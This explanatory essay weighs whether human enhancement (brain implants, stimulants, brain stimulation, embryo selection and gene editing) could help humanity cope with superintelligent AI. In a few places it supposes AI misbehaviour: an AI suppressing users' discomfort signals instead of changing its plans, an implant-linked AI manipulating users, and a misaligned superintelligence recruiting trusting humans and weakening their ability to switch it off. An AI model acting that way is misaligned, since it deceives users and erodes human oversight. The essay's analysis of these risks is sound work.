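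An implant might help with alignment by giving an AI better evidence of what people want. Jiang lists error signals, attention and emotion among the things a good interface could detect. An AI that could tell when its user was uncomfortable with a plan might stop before she found the words to object. But an AI trained to avoid signals of discomfort might learn to suppress them instead of changing the plan, much as Yudkowsky's imagined AI produced tiny smiling faces instead of happiness.

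An implant would also have to distinguish a person's decisions from the rest of her brain activity. Someone may prepare an angry reply and then decide not to send it. Jiang points out that a speech decoder must separate the words a user wants to say from words she is reading silently, imagining or deliberately holding back. The user therefore has to confirm which words she means to express, and this takes time however many electrodes she has. In 2025, Stanford researchers tested one solution, an inner-speech decoder that stayed locked until the user thought of a password, which it recognised more than 98% of the time.

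### What happened to human-computer teams

People have been working with computers for decades, so there is some evidence about what humans add to a partnership.

In 1998 Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a chess match in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier in ordinary rapid games, but with computers they drew 3–3. The computers checked the calculations for both players, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage. In 2005 two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good process for working with a computer could matter more than the strength of the human player.

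Human-computer teams were better at chess than computers alone for perhaps 15 or 20 years. This seemed to support merging, and people often cited it as evidence that humans and machines would go on being better together. But as chess programs kept improving, the human contribution almost disappeared. Today's best programs are so much stronger than any grandmaster that a human who overrules one will usually make its play worse. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days for each move, almost every game now ends in a draw.

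An example with invented numbers shows why this can happen. Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 63% of the questions. They disagree on another 34%, with the AI right on 27% and the person on 7%. If the person settles disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair gets 63% + 17% = 80% right, which is worse than the AI alone. To improve on the AI, she has to choose the right answer in more than 27 out of every 34 disagreements, or about 79%. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99%, she has to choose correctly in about 98% of them.

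Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern after combining the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to gain when the humans were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better. They also did worse at making decisions than at creative tasks such as writing. The AI systems in these experiments were much weaker than today's, so the averages are mainly of historical interest. But if the pattern holds, better AI would make it harder for people to contribute.

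Some later studies fit this pattern. Goh and colleagues (2024) asked 50 doctors to diagnose difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, those who couldn't scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. Many of the doctors had access to a better answer than their own but didn't use it.

Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. The AI models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they received the whole scenario directly, but people who used the same models did so in less than 35%. Information was lost between the people and the models, partly because people didn't know which symptoms to mention and sometimes ignored good suggestions. Slow typing caused neither problem, so the faster connection Musk proposes would have done little to fix them.

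These results are about answer quality, and people may want to stay in charge even when that makes the answers worse. A patient can reasonably refuse a treatment that an excellent doctor recommends. But Musk's third premise is that joining with an AI would make people powerful enough to keep up. People lose much of a better adviser's power if they keep overruling it, and they in effect hand over control if they never do.

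### Influence in the other direction

A connection that gives a person more access to an AI may also give the AI, or its owner, more access to her. Erler and Müller discuss two risks. A criminal might hijack an implant and harm the user or other people, or the company that sells an AI adviser might program it to push users towards choices that suit the company or its business partners.

The danger depends partly on whether the device can write to the brain as well as read from it. Altman said in 2025 that he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and that he might want the interface to be read-only. A read-only device could not directly stimulate pleasure or fear, but the AI could still influence the user through its answers, and it would have far more information about her than a chatbot does now. Jiang notes that interfaces may increasingly detect fatigue, emotion, attention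 and words a person has considered but not said. An AI that could detect which arguments moved her before she had decided what she thought of them would be well placed to manipulate her.

An implant could also make manipulation harder to notice. When a friend recommends a car, we know where the idea came from and can ask whether he is getting a commission. If a suggestion from an implant felt like the user's own idea, she might never think to question it. Speech implants already raise a mild version of this problem, because the language model determines some of the words. A user can read the sentence and correct it, but checking a stream of suggestions mixed in with her own thoughts would be much harder.

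The most worrying case is a misaligned superintelligence. It might seek human allies, and implants would give it direct access to people who already trusted it. Merging would then weaken one of the few protections people have, their ability to think separately from the AI and decide to switch it off.

### Would it still be the same person?

In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that someone who tries to merge with AI may not survive the process. Many enthusiasts for merging believe that a person is essentially a pattern of memories and ways of thinking, and so can survive changes to her body as long as the pattern continues. But radical enhancement is meant to change how she thinks. If it changes the pattern enough, by the enthusiasts' own theory it replaces her with somebody else.

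Schneider also thinks nobody knows whether microchips can support consciousness. If they can't, someone replacing parts of her brain with chips might gradually lose her inner life while still talking and behaving normally. Even if they can, the resulting mind might not be hers. Schneider does not claim to know at what point a person would cease to exist, and she thinks this uncertainty is a good reason for caution.

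Growing up changes people enormously, but it is slow, and most of the changes build on one another. A woman of 40 has few of the memories, beliefs or tastes she had at four, yet we don't usually say that the child has died. Someone who received a mind thousands of times more powerful than her own in a single operation would have much less in common with her earlier self.

The objection is also much stronger against some kinds of merging than others. Neuralink's present implant reads signals and leaves nearly all of the brain unchanged, so it threatens someone's identity no more than a keyboard does. The problem arises only if machines replace much of the brain or do most of the thinking. Unfortunately, those versions are also the most likely to let someone match a superintelligence.

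Schneider's question matters even to people who only care whether the enhanced person keeps the same values. A change drastic enough to make philosophers doubt whether someone is still the same person would also be a reason to worry that their values had drifted.

### Keeping up with a moving target

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) list brain-computer interfaces among measures that might stop an AI from gaining a decisive advantage over humanity. They add that the technology might arrive too late to help, and that enhancement could reduce some risks while increasing others, for example if enhanced humans built an unsafe AI.

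Kitamura's paper assumes that AI ability grows exponentially and that a brain-computer interface can raise human ability only up to a fixed limit. It concludes that people with an interface alone would eventually fall behind, and suggests adding lab-grown brain tissue, though it accepts that large amounts of this tissue might threaten a person's sense of self. A one-off improvement would help only briefly if AI ability kept growing exponentially. If AI ability doubled every year, an implant that made people ten times as capable would let them keep up for about 3.3 years longer (log₂10), and one that made them 100 times as capable would do so for about 6.6 years. However, AI progress may slow down, and there is no single scale for measuring both human and AI ability.

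Implants would also reach most people slowly, if at all. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Neuralink hoped to be implanting 20,000 people per year by 2031. At that rate it would take about 4,000 years to reach 1% of the world's population. Production could grow much faster than this, but for a long time only a small group would have the best implants. If these let people share in the power of a superintelligence, everyone else would have to worry about the people who had them as well as the AI. Those people would be in much the same position as the dictator with an army of obedient AI systems.

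The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised a more basic objection in *Human Compatible* (2019). He remarked that if people need brain surgery just to survive the threat from their own technology, they have perhaps made a mistake somewhere. This doesn't show that merging would fail, and people already accept some inconvenience to protect themselves from their own inventions, such as wearing seat belts in cars. But a seat belt is cheap, and anyone who dislikes it can avoid driving. Someone who refused an implant would still have to live in a world with superintelligent AI, so an implant that companies present as an enhancement might in practice be compulsory. Russell would prefer engineers to build AI that people can control without altering themselves.

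## How far drugs, stimulation and genetics can raise human intelligence

Some methods of cognitive enhancement would improve the brain itself instead of connecting it to a computer. They range from an extra year at school, which millions of people have had, to rewriting hundreds of genes, which nobody has tried. None is likely to produce a superintelligent human soon, but much smaller gains would satisfy people who mainly want better alignment researchers.

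Most of the evidence concerns IQ. Test makers scale IQ scores to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 1 in 740 score above 145.

Evolution gives us a general reason to doubt that raising IQ will be easy. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who campaigns for genetic enhancement as a protection against AI, calls this "Algernon's law" in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). If a simple change would make brains smarter without a drawback, it would probably have evolved already, so a change that hasn't evolved is likely to have one. But some of these drawbacks no longer matter. A brain that burned more energy might have starved our ancestors, while most people today could just eat more.

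### Another year of school

Education has the best evidence of any method. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 142 estimates from studies with 615,812 participants. Clever children tend to stay in education longer, so simply comparing graduates with other people would exaggerate education's effect. The studies dealt with this in three ways.

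| What the researchers compared | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|
| Adults with similar test scores when young but different amounts of education | 1.2 IQ points |
| People before and after a government made everyone stay at school longer | 2.1 IQ points |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 IQ points |

Norway is an example of the second kind. It raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. According to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?*, each extra year raised men's scores at age 19 by about 3.7 points. The 5.2-point estimate is the least useful for predicting adult intelligence, because it comes from children aged about ten and no study that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found checked whether the gain lasted.

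Even the estimate of 1.2 points may be too high. Suppose two children both score 110, but one had a bad day and is cleverer than her score suggests. She is more likely to go to university, and when she scores higher as an adult, the gain will look like an effect of university. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for this bias in data on British people born in 1970, and for an adult test that was too easy to separate the best performers. They estimated that higher education adds only 0.4 points per year.

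It is also unclear whether the gains from each year add up, or whether education improves general intelligence as well as particular skills. Either way, more education offers little to someone who already has a PhD. At 0.4 points per year, four more years of study would add 1.6 points and take four years away from research.

### Pills for healthy people

Stimulants take effect much faster than schooling. Modafinil treats excessive sleepiness, and methylphenidate, often sold as Ritalin, treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Some students and office workers take them in the hope of thinking better.

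*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of healthy people who were not short of sleep. Modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate by 0.21, while d-amphetamine had no effect. These gains would be about 2 and 3 points on an IQ scale, though the studies tested skills such as memory and attention rather than IQ. A separate analysis, *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer*, found a gain of 0.10 standard deviations and concluded that modafinil had limited potential except in people short of sleep.

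Research requires more than attention. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested stimulants on a harder kind of problem, in which participants chose items to put in a bag with a weight limit so that the contents were worth as much as possible. Suppose the bag can carry 10 kg, and the items are a 6 kg lamp worth £30 and two 5 kg clocks worth £24 each. The lamp is worth the most per kilogram, but packing it leaves no room for a clock, so the best choice is to take both clocks. With a dozen items, there are too many combinations to check one by one.

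Forty people tried these problems on four occasions, taking a placebo or one of three stimulants each time. On the drugs, they tended to spend longer on each problem and move more items in and out of the bag. They found the best answer about as often as on the placebo, but the average value of their bags was slightly lower and each move achieved less. Their first attempts at filling the bag were also more random.

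People who made above-average progress per move on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while people who had been below average tended to rise above it. This reversal was not visible in the averages. The sample was small, at forty people, and each took only one dose of each drug. But if the reversal is real, stimulants could do the most harm to the researchers whose judgement matters most.

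### Currents through the scalp

Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current through electrodes on the scalp, often while the person practises a task. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 trials in healthy adults that compared training with real stimulation to the same training with sham stimulation. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, improved by 0.19 standard deviations more with real stimulation.

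The extra gain was 0.42 on tasks that people had practised and 0.13 on other memory tasks, though the 0.13 could easily be chance. The difference between the two could also be chance, so the trials don't prove that the benefit is limited to practised tasks, but they give little reason to expect a general improvement. Wang and colleagues assessed 40 sets of results and judged only one to be at low risk of bias.

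*Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation* (Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 72 young adults learned to solve new arithmetic problems over five days. Applying a randomly varying electrical current to an area at the front of the brain helped participants calculate faster, mainly those who started with weaker links between the front and the upper back of the brain. People with weaker links otherwise tended to learn less well.

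This could be valuable in a school, but it doesn't help much with producing someone more intelligent than Einstein. Benson-Tilsen similarly thinks that magnetic stimulation of the brain might remove obstacles to good thinking but probably wouldn't give anyone deeper insights than they already have on their best days.

Stimulation can also involve the kind of trade-offs that Algernon's law predicts. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh. Stimulating one part of the brain helped people learn numerical material but made it harder for them to use that material automatically, while stimulating another part had the opposite effects.

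### Choosing among embryos

Genes offer more room for improvement because they account for much of the difference between people's IQs. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos and must decide which to transfer to the womb first. A laboratory can test a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the tiny effects of many genetic variants. The parents could then choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

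The expected gain over a random choice is:

expected best of n draws × spread among siblings × accuracy of the predictor

The first term is how far the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. For ten draws it is 1.54. The spread is the standard deviation of the genetic part of IQ among one couple's embryos, about 7.5 points. Accuracy is the correlation between the embryos' predicted and real genetic differences.

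With ten embryos and a perfect predictor (an accuracy of 1), the gain is 1.54 × 7.5 × 1, or about 11.5 IQ points. With an accuracy of 0.4, the gain falls to about 4.6 points.

| Number of embryos | Gain with a perfect predictor | Gain with an accuracy of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 9.7 |

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom used this method in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), and their estimates for 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 embryos, which they presented as maximum gains, match the middle column. The gain grows more slowly than the number of embryos, because each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far. Many embryos also fail to become babies. If half of a couple's ten embryos would fail, the child is effectively the best of about five, and the gain at an accuracy of 0.4 falls to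 about 3.5 points.

An accuracy of 0.4 is plausible but uncertain. Benson-Tilsen cites a score that explains more than 12% of the variation in IQ. If genes account for half of that variation, as a spread of 7.5 implies, the score's accuracy would be √(0.12/0.5), or about 0.49. But part of a score's success in the general population comes from family circumstances, because parents with high scores pass on their genes and also tend to provide more books and better schools. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so that part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing between them. Scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' participants, who were mostly of European descent.

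### What the companies claim

In October 2024 The Guardian reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was telling couples that selecting among their embryos could raise their child's IQ by more than six points, and was charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos. By the formula above, a six-point gain from 100 embryos requires a predictor with an accuracy of about 0.32, so the claim is not absurd. But very few couples have 100 embryos, and with five the same predictor would add about 2.8 points.

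By August 2025 two more American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, were openly offering IQ predictions. The Wall Street Journal reported prices of about $6,000 and up to $50,000. Shai Carmi, a geneticist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who doesn't sell the tests, told the newspaper that choosing the embryo with the highest prediction might add three or four IQ points on average. In 2019, when the scores were weaker, he and his colleagues estimated 2.5 points. They also studied large families with adult children and found that the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest.

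The companies and independent geneticists differ by only a few IQ points on the average gain, but they disagree more about whether anyone should sell the tests yet. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics said in 2024 that clinics should not offer polygenic screening of embryos as a service. Sasha Gusev, a geneticist at Harvard Medical School, warned that parents who choose the highest predicted IQ might also unknowingly choose a higher risk of autism.

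A gain of four or five points would hardly be noticeable in one child, but it could matter across a population. If a large group's average rose by 4.6 points and its spread stayed the same, about three and a half times as many of its members would have an IQ above 160. Most parents don't use IVF, though, and few would go through it just for this gain.

### Repeating the selection

Ordinary embryo selection can only choose among the combinations of genes that two parents happen to produce. Iterated embryo selection would go further by breeding several generations in a laboratory:

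1. Researchers create embryos and pick those with the highest scores.
2. They turn stem cells from those embryos into eggs and sperm.
3. They combine these to make new embryos and start again.

Each generation of embryos might take months instead of decades, and only an embryo from the last would become a baby. [Shulman and Bostrom] estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each of five generations would add less than 65 IQ points, and ten generations less than 130.

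These projections are speculative because nobody can yet do the second step safely in humans. Scientists have bred healthy mice from lab-grown eggs. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making human eggs from skin cells, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

The projections also assume that the predictor is very accurate and stays that way. At an accuracy of 0.4, the limit of 65 points would fall to 26. Accuracy would probably drop further with each generation, because selection uses up the variation that the predictor can detect. Researchers also estimate the effects of genes from ordinary people, who each have a mixture of helpful and unhelpful variants. An embryo with nearly all the helpful variants would be unlike anyone they had studied, so its predicted score might be a poor guide to its intelligence.

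Benson-Tilsen favours a related method that would select among cells without making an embryo at each step. He very roughly estimates that it could produce enough selection to add 50 IQ points for about $100,000 and in a few months, once scientists can make cells divide in a dish as they do when forming eggs and sperm. The main obstacle he sees is epigenetic. Cells carry chemical marks that determine which genes they use, and a cell with excellent genes but the wrong marks may not develop into a healthy baby. Nobody knows how to set all the marks correctly. (His summary table compares the methods with numbers that he cheerfully says he made up.)

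### Editing genes

Gene editing would directly change the variants that affect IQ, but a single edit would do very little because each common variant has only a tiny effect. If each edit added 0.2 points, adding 50 points would take 250 successful edits and no serious mistakes. Researchers would also have to know which variants cause differences in IQ, since a genetic score can predict IQ well using variants that merely tend to be inherited with the causal ones.

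Embryo editing has a poor record so far. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to resist HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. He had tried to change just one gene. In a 2025 paper in Nature, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues calculated that editing a fairly small number of variants could greatly reduce the risk of diseases such as diabetes and schizophrenia. They cited a prediction that editing many variants at once would become feasible within three decades. Their calculations covered disease, which is easier to define and measure than intelligence.

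A commenter on one of Benson-Tilsen's posts objected that the evidence covers only small, separate genetic effects, so it would be a serious error to assume that hundreds of them would still add up without side effects when combined. Measuring the side effects would take decades. The objection seems right for gains of 50 IQ points or more. It is much weaker against choosing among embryos a couple has already produced, since those are ordinary combinations of their parents' genes.

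Adults would benefit much sooner from gene editing, if it worked on them. In 2025 doctors treated a baby with a rare liver disease using an edit designed for him alone. But the particles that carry the editing tool pass easily from the blood into the liver, while a barrier keeps most of them out of the brain. Benson-Tilsen adds that editing tools damage DNA, that many cells would not receive the edits, and that some genes act only while the brain is growing. His optimistic limit is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. No experiment has shown that editing genes in an adult's brain could raise intelligence.

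He has looked less closely at drugs that would imitate the chemical signals of a developing brain, which might restore a childlike ability to learn. Another idea is to transplant at least 100 million laboratory-grown neurons into someone's brain. That would add only about 0.1% to the existing 86 billion, and the new cells would have to connect usefully with the old ones. Even supporters of these ideas admit there is little research to draw on. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that few researchers have directly discussed how to enhance human intelligence.

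### Seven standard deviations

Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above average. He thinks making AI safe will require solving philosophical problems that people alive today couldn't solve in the few decades available. He stops at seven because larger changes would bring more risk.

Seven standard deviations above average is an IQ of 205. If scores followed a bell curve that far, about 1 in 780 billion people would reach it, which is one person in nearly a hundred times the world's population. About 1 in a billion would reach six standard deviations, or an IQ of 190, so about eight people alive today would qualify. The target is therefore slightly above the highest IQ we should expect anyone alive today to have.

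His own estimate of what genetics could do is well below this. He expects that laboratories could produce a genome with a polygenic score ten standard deviations above average. A score that explains 12% of the variation in IQ has a correlation of about 0.35 with IQ, which he rounds down to one-third. The expected gain is therefore 10 × 1/3, or about 3.3 standard deviations, which is about 50 IQ points. For the same genome to produce a gain of seven standard deviations, the correlation would have to be 0.7, so the score would have to explain about half of the variation.

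Luck could make up some of the difference. People with the same score would still vary, with a standard deviation of about 0.94 (√(1 − 1/9)). Someone with an expected value of 3.3 would have to exceed it by about 3.9 of these smaller standard deviations to reach the target, which happens about once in 20,000 cases. About 50 in a million enhanced children would reach it. That is far more than the world has now, but a million families would have to take part.

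All of this assumes that the bell curve and the straight-line prediction still hold far outside the tested range. A test maker who sets the scale by testing 2,000 people should expect about three of them to score above 145 and none above 160. No test could measure an IQ of 205, and it isn't clear what the number would mean.

IQ may also be the wrong thing to raise. Most test questions take a few minutes and have a known answer. Someone working on alignment might spend years on a question that nobody has stated properly, with no known answer to check her work against. Benson-Tilsen calls IQ a "very imperfect" substitute for problem-solving ability, though he thinks it is good enough. He also wants creativity, wisdom, taste and judgement.

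Suppose that research ability has a correlation of 0.5 with IQ. People seven standard deviations above the mean in IQ would then average only 3.5 above the mean in research ability. About 1 in 4,300 people, or nearly two million worldwide, are already that good. The correlation is invented, and some of the enhanced people would be far better than their group's average. But the example shows how much the plan depends on IQ being the ability that alignment research requires.

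*FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), also by Benson-Tilsen, accepts that traits such as wisdom, sanity and persistence are probably even harder to raise than intelligence. He proposes enhancing many people and hoping that some have the other qualities by chance. If 1 in 100 had the right combination, a programme would have to produce 1,000 brilliant people to get ten who could do the work.

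### A child born in 2027

Adults can take drugs now, but a child born in 2027 from a selected embryo would not be ready to work as a researcher until around 2050. Forecasts published in 2026 disagree about how advanced AI will be by then.

| Forecast | Date | Child's age |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | 1 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | 5 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047 | About 20 |
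| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | About 23 |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make predictions, and its dates are from July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute published its survey in June. The survey used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which requires AI to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought was 80% likely. The institute has said that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

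The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in April 2026 that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, their length would grow more than sixfold for each year the child aged.

The comparison is worse for enhancement than it looks in the table. A child selected as an embryo in 2027 would gain only a few IQ points. The methods that might add 50 points need years of research before the first baby, and more to check that they are safe. If that took until 2037, the first of these children would be old enough to work as researchers around 2060. AI might speed up the laboratory work, but the children would still need as long to grow up.

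Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement of embryos would be "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years, but he thinks people are too confident that it will. In his view, today's systems mostly copy skills that humans have already worked out and written down, and are still much worse than people at learning from few examples and inventing good new concepts. He therefore doubts that researchers have found most of the ideas AGI would need.

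He also argues that a small chance of having enough time is worth preparing for. In one example, he assumes a 5% chance each year that AGI arrives, if it hasn't already. The chance of reaching 2050 without it, starting from 2027, would be 0.95²³, or about 31%. With a 10% chance each year, it would be about 9%. He calculates that using enhancement to make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce the total risk by about 5 percentage points in the first case (0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰) and 1 point in the second.

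The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the enhanced people would be certain to succeed. With a one-in-five chance of success, the benefits would fall to about 1 point and 0.2 points. Even 0.2 points might be worth a lot of money if the alternative is extinction, though spending the money elsewhere might do more.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that enhancing adults would save much time without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Geneticists can learn which variants affect intelligence by studying living people. Nobody has similar data on how to improve an adult brain, so researchers would have to try one treatment after another, and each trial might take months or years. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it would make a person better at philosophy. Human volunteers get better at intelligence tests with practice, which makes a real improvement hard to detect.

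His other reply is that governments might halt the development of AGI. A halt would be much more useful if people had a plan for ending it safely, and he thinks smarter humans could be that plan. But if AGI would otherwise arrive in 2032, as the Metaculus forecasters expect, a halt would have to delay it by about 18 years for the child born in 2027 to help, and by about 28 years for one born in 2037.

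## Whether smarter humans would lower the risk

Some people who favor enhancing humans because of AI want humans who could match a superintelligent AI in power. Others want people smart enough to solve alignment, or to govern AI better, before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Matching AI in power is much harder than solving alignment in advance, because AI systems can run many copies of themselves and keep improving. People who solve alignment don't have to be as capable as the AI, just as the engineers who design a crane don't have to be as strong as it is. But they do have to finish before somebody else builds an unsafe AI.

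### Knowing when a solution is right

Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people to work on alignment. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they say that alignment doesn't look fundamentally unsolvable, but that today's researchers believing they have a solution is only weak evidence that they do. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they had found how to turn lead into gold. People could learn chemistry from such mistakes because none of them could wipe out humanity, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a superintelligence to leave room for learning that way.

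Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten proposed solutions would work, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 proposals, they approve 9 good ones and 18 bad ones, so an approved proposal has a one-in-three chance of working. To raise that chance to 99%, they would have to approve no more than about one in 1,000 of the bad proposals. So besides good ideas, the researchers need an extraordinary ability to notice their own mistakes.

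Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people slightly beyond Einstein's level would have this ability. They admire Einstein because he worked out general relativity from a few hints in the evidence, long before satellite clocks would have made its effects obvious. But it isn't clear that intelligence brings this kind of self-knowledge, since Isaac Newton was exceptionally intelligent and still spent decades on alchemy.

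Many AI researchers would rather have AI systems do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem the best humans could not would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its proposals were safe. Other people might also struggle to check an enhanced researcher's proposals, so the plan to enhance humans relies on her being "pre-aligned", with the same basic motives as everyone else.

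The enhancement proposal also relies on AI development stopping first. Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancement "is not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032". They don't expect enhanced researchers to win a six-year race against the AI industry. They want governments to shut down the leading AI companies, after which many enhanced researchers would have years or decades to work on the problem. They are unsure that this would succeed, and also want humanity to explore other options that don't involve AI.

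### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In 2001 Yudkowsky called it "both likely and desirable" that the first minds beyond the human level would be AI. He thought that if power corrupts only humans, as he believed, a Friendly AI should become superintelligent as fast as it could.

Yudkowsky was never against human enhancement. A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quotes him as writing in December 2002 that he would like to see organisations work on it. He offered to share his ideas with them if somebody provided at least $100 million a year and resolved the legal problems with the FDA. He added that humanity wasn't attentive enough to support such projects, while computers kept getting faster.

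In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that he had considered both AI and human enhancement at the start of his career and chose AI mainly because he didn't expect enhancement to arrive in time. He compared enhancing a brain to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, and thought building the aircraft from scratch would be easier. He also warned that a human much smarter than anyone alive would be a global catastrophic risk, because she might be able to build a self-improving AI. Even so, he concluded that humanity's choice was probably between "becoming smarter or becoming extinct", and he expected people to take the AI route.

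By 2023 he had reversed the order. He told an interviewer that a sane planet would shut down AI development and work on making people smarter, which had a chance of going right, unlike building an extremely smart AI. He would have allowed AI trained only on biology, because it might speed up the work. He doubted there would be time for genetically engineered humans. In an online discussion he summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment". The Trajectory's *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway* is a podcast interview with him on the same theme.

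His opinion of AI changed far more than his opinion of people, since he no longer expects anyone to build a well-designed Friendly AI soon. In 2008 he said he would not accept a strategy that failed if enhancement took longer than AI. He answers that objection by proposing to stop AI first, but this plan depends on a political agreement that doesn't exist.

### The case for more brainpower

In November 2025, Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, gave his reasons for supporting enhancement in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, and X-risk for existential risk, here meaning the risk that AI kills everyone.

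Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument uses the reversal test, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006 to detect bias towards the status quo. Under the test, someone who thinks that increasing something would be bad must also consider whether decreasing it would be good. If she thinks both would be bad, she has to explain why the present amount happens to be best. Benson-Tilsen says that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce existential risk, and that today's level is unlikely to be ideal, so making people more intelligent probably would reduce it. He adds that this isn't really a proof.

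It isn't obvious that greater intelligence makes humanity safer, because people who weren't clever enough to build advanced AI would be safe from it. If everyone lost 15 IQ points, the number of people scoring above 145 on today's scale would fall by a factor of about 43, and AI research would presumably slow down a great deal. People would also be worse at handling everything else, including AI if they eventually built it, but one could reasonably argue that a less intelligent humanity would still be safer for the next century.

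The test also allows for things that are already at their best level, such as human body temperature, because the rest of the body has evolved to work at 37°C. Benson-Tilsen himself later suggested that society might be similar, because its ways of controlling dangerous technology have adapted to people as they are, and a fast change in people could disrupt them. If so, this is mainly a reason to enhance people slowly.

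He also argues that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. He thinks it is likewise much easier to make an AI that kills everyone than one that benefits humanity. People who keep building dangerous systems can learn from each failure until one works, while safety researchers may get only one attempt at a superintelligence. Safety researchers therefore have to rely more on thinking than on experiments, so they should gain more from extra intelligence.

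Benson-Tilsen expects that enhancement would also weaken the motive for building AGI. The usual argument for AGI is that it would cure diseases, make scientific discoveries and create wealth. If millions of geniuses were already doing this, there would be less reason to risk building AGI, and companies would find it harder to justify building it in public.

Making humans smarter would probably affect voters more than companies. By the estimates in the 2026 memo on brain emulation, AI is already far cheaper than a senior professional. A genius would probably cost even more, take more than 20 years to raise and be impossible to copy, so an employer would still have good reason to want the AI.

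Benson-Tilsen also hopes that smarter AI researchers would see the danger and stop. He thinks a better understanding of AI would make its risks feel real, just as understanding how infection works makes us fear a needle that has just been in an HIV-positive patient. If nearly all the smartest people said that AGI was too dangerous to build, other researchers would find it harder to ignore them.

Understanding a danger doesn't always stop people from contributing to it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies went on building more powerful systems. Each could say that if it stopped, a less careful rival would take its place. Greater intelligence would not remove that problem, but it might help people negotiate a way out of it.

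### The case against, by the same author

Benson-Tilsen then listed, in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, every reason he could think of why enhancement might increase the danger. He doesn't believe many of them, but says some give him real pause. He assumes that enhancement would add around 30 to 50 IQ points and be open to everyone.

One worry is that enhanced people would join AI companies. Clever people often like ambitious technical problems that they can work on with few others, and AI research also offers money and status. Companies would have strong reasons to recruit them. Children who grew up hearing about both the dangers of AI and the salaries might be swayed more by the salaries, as many researchers apparently are now.

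Another is that enhancement would speed up AI research more than regulation. Finding new ways for machines to learn takes difficult ideas, which cleverer people would have more often. Regulation depends more on patient work, such as explaining the danger, negotiating treaties and giving politicians time to absorb the problem. Most of the adults involved would not be enhanced. Researchers might eventually get so far ahead that regulators could no longer control them, much as governments lost control of online piracy.

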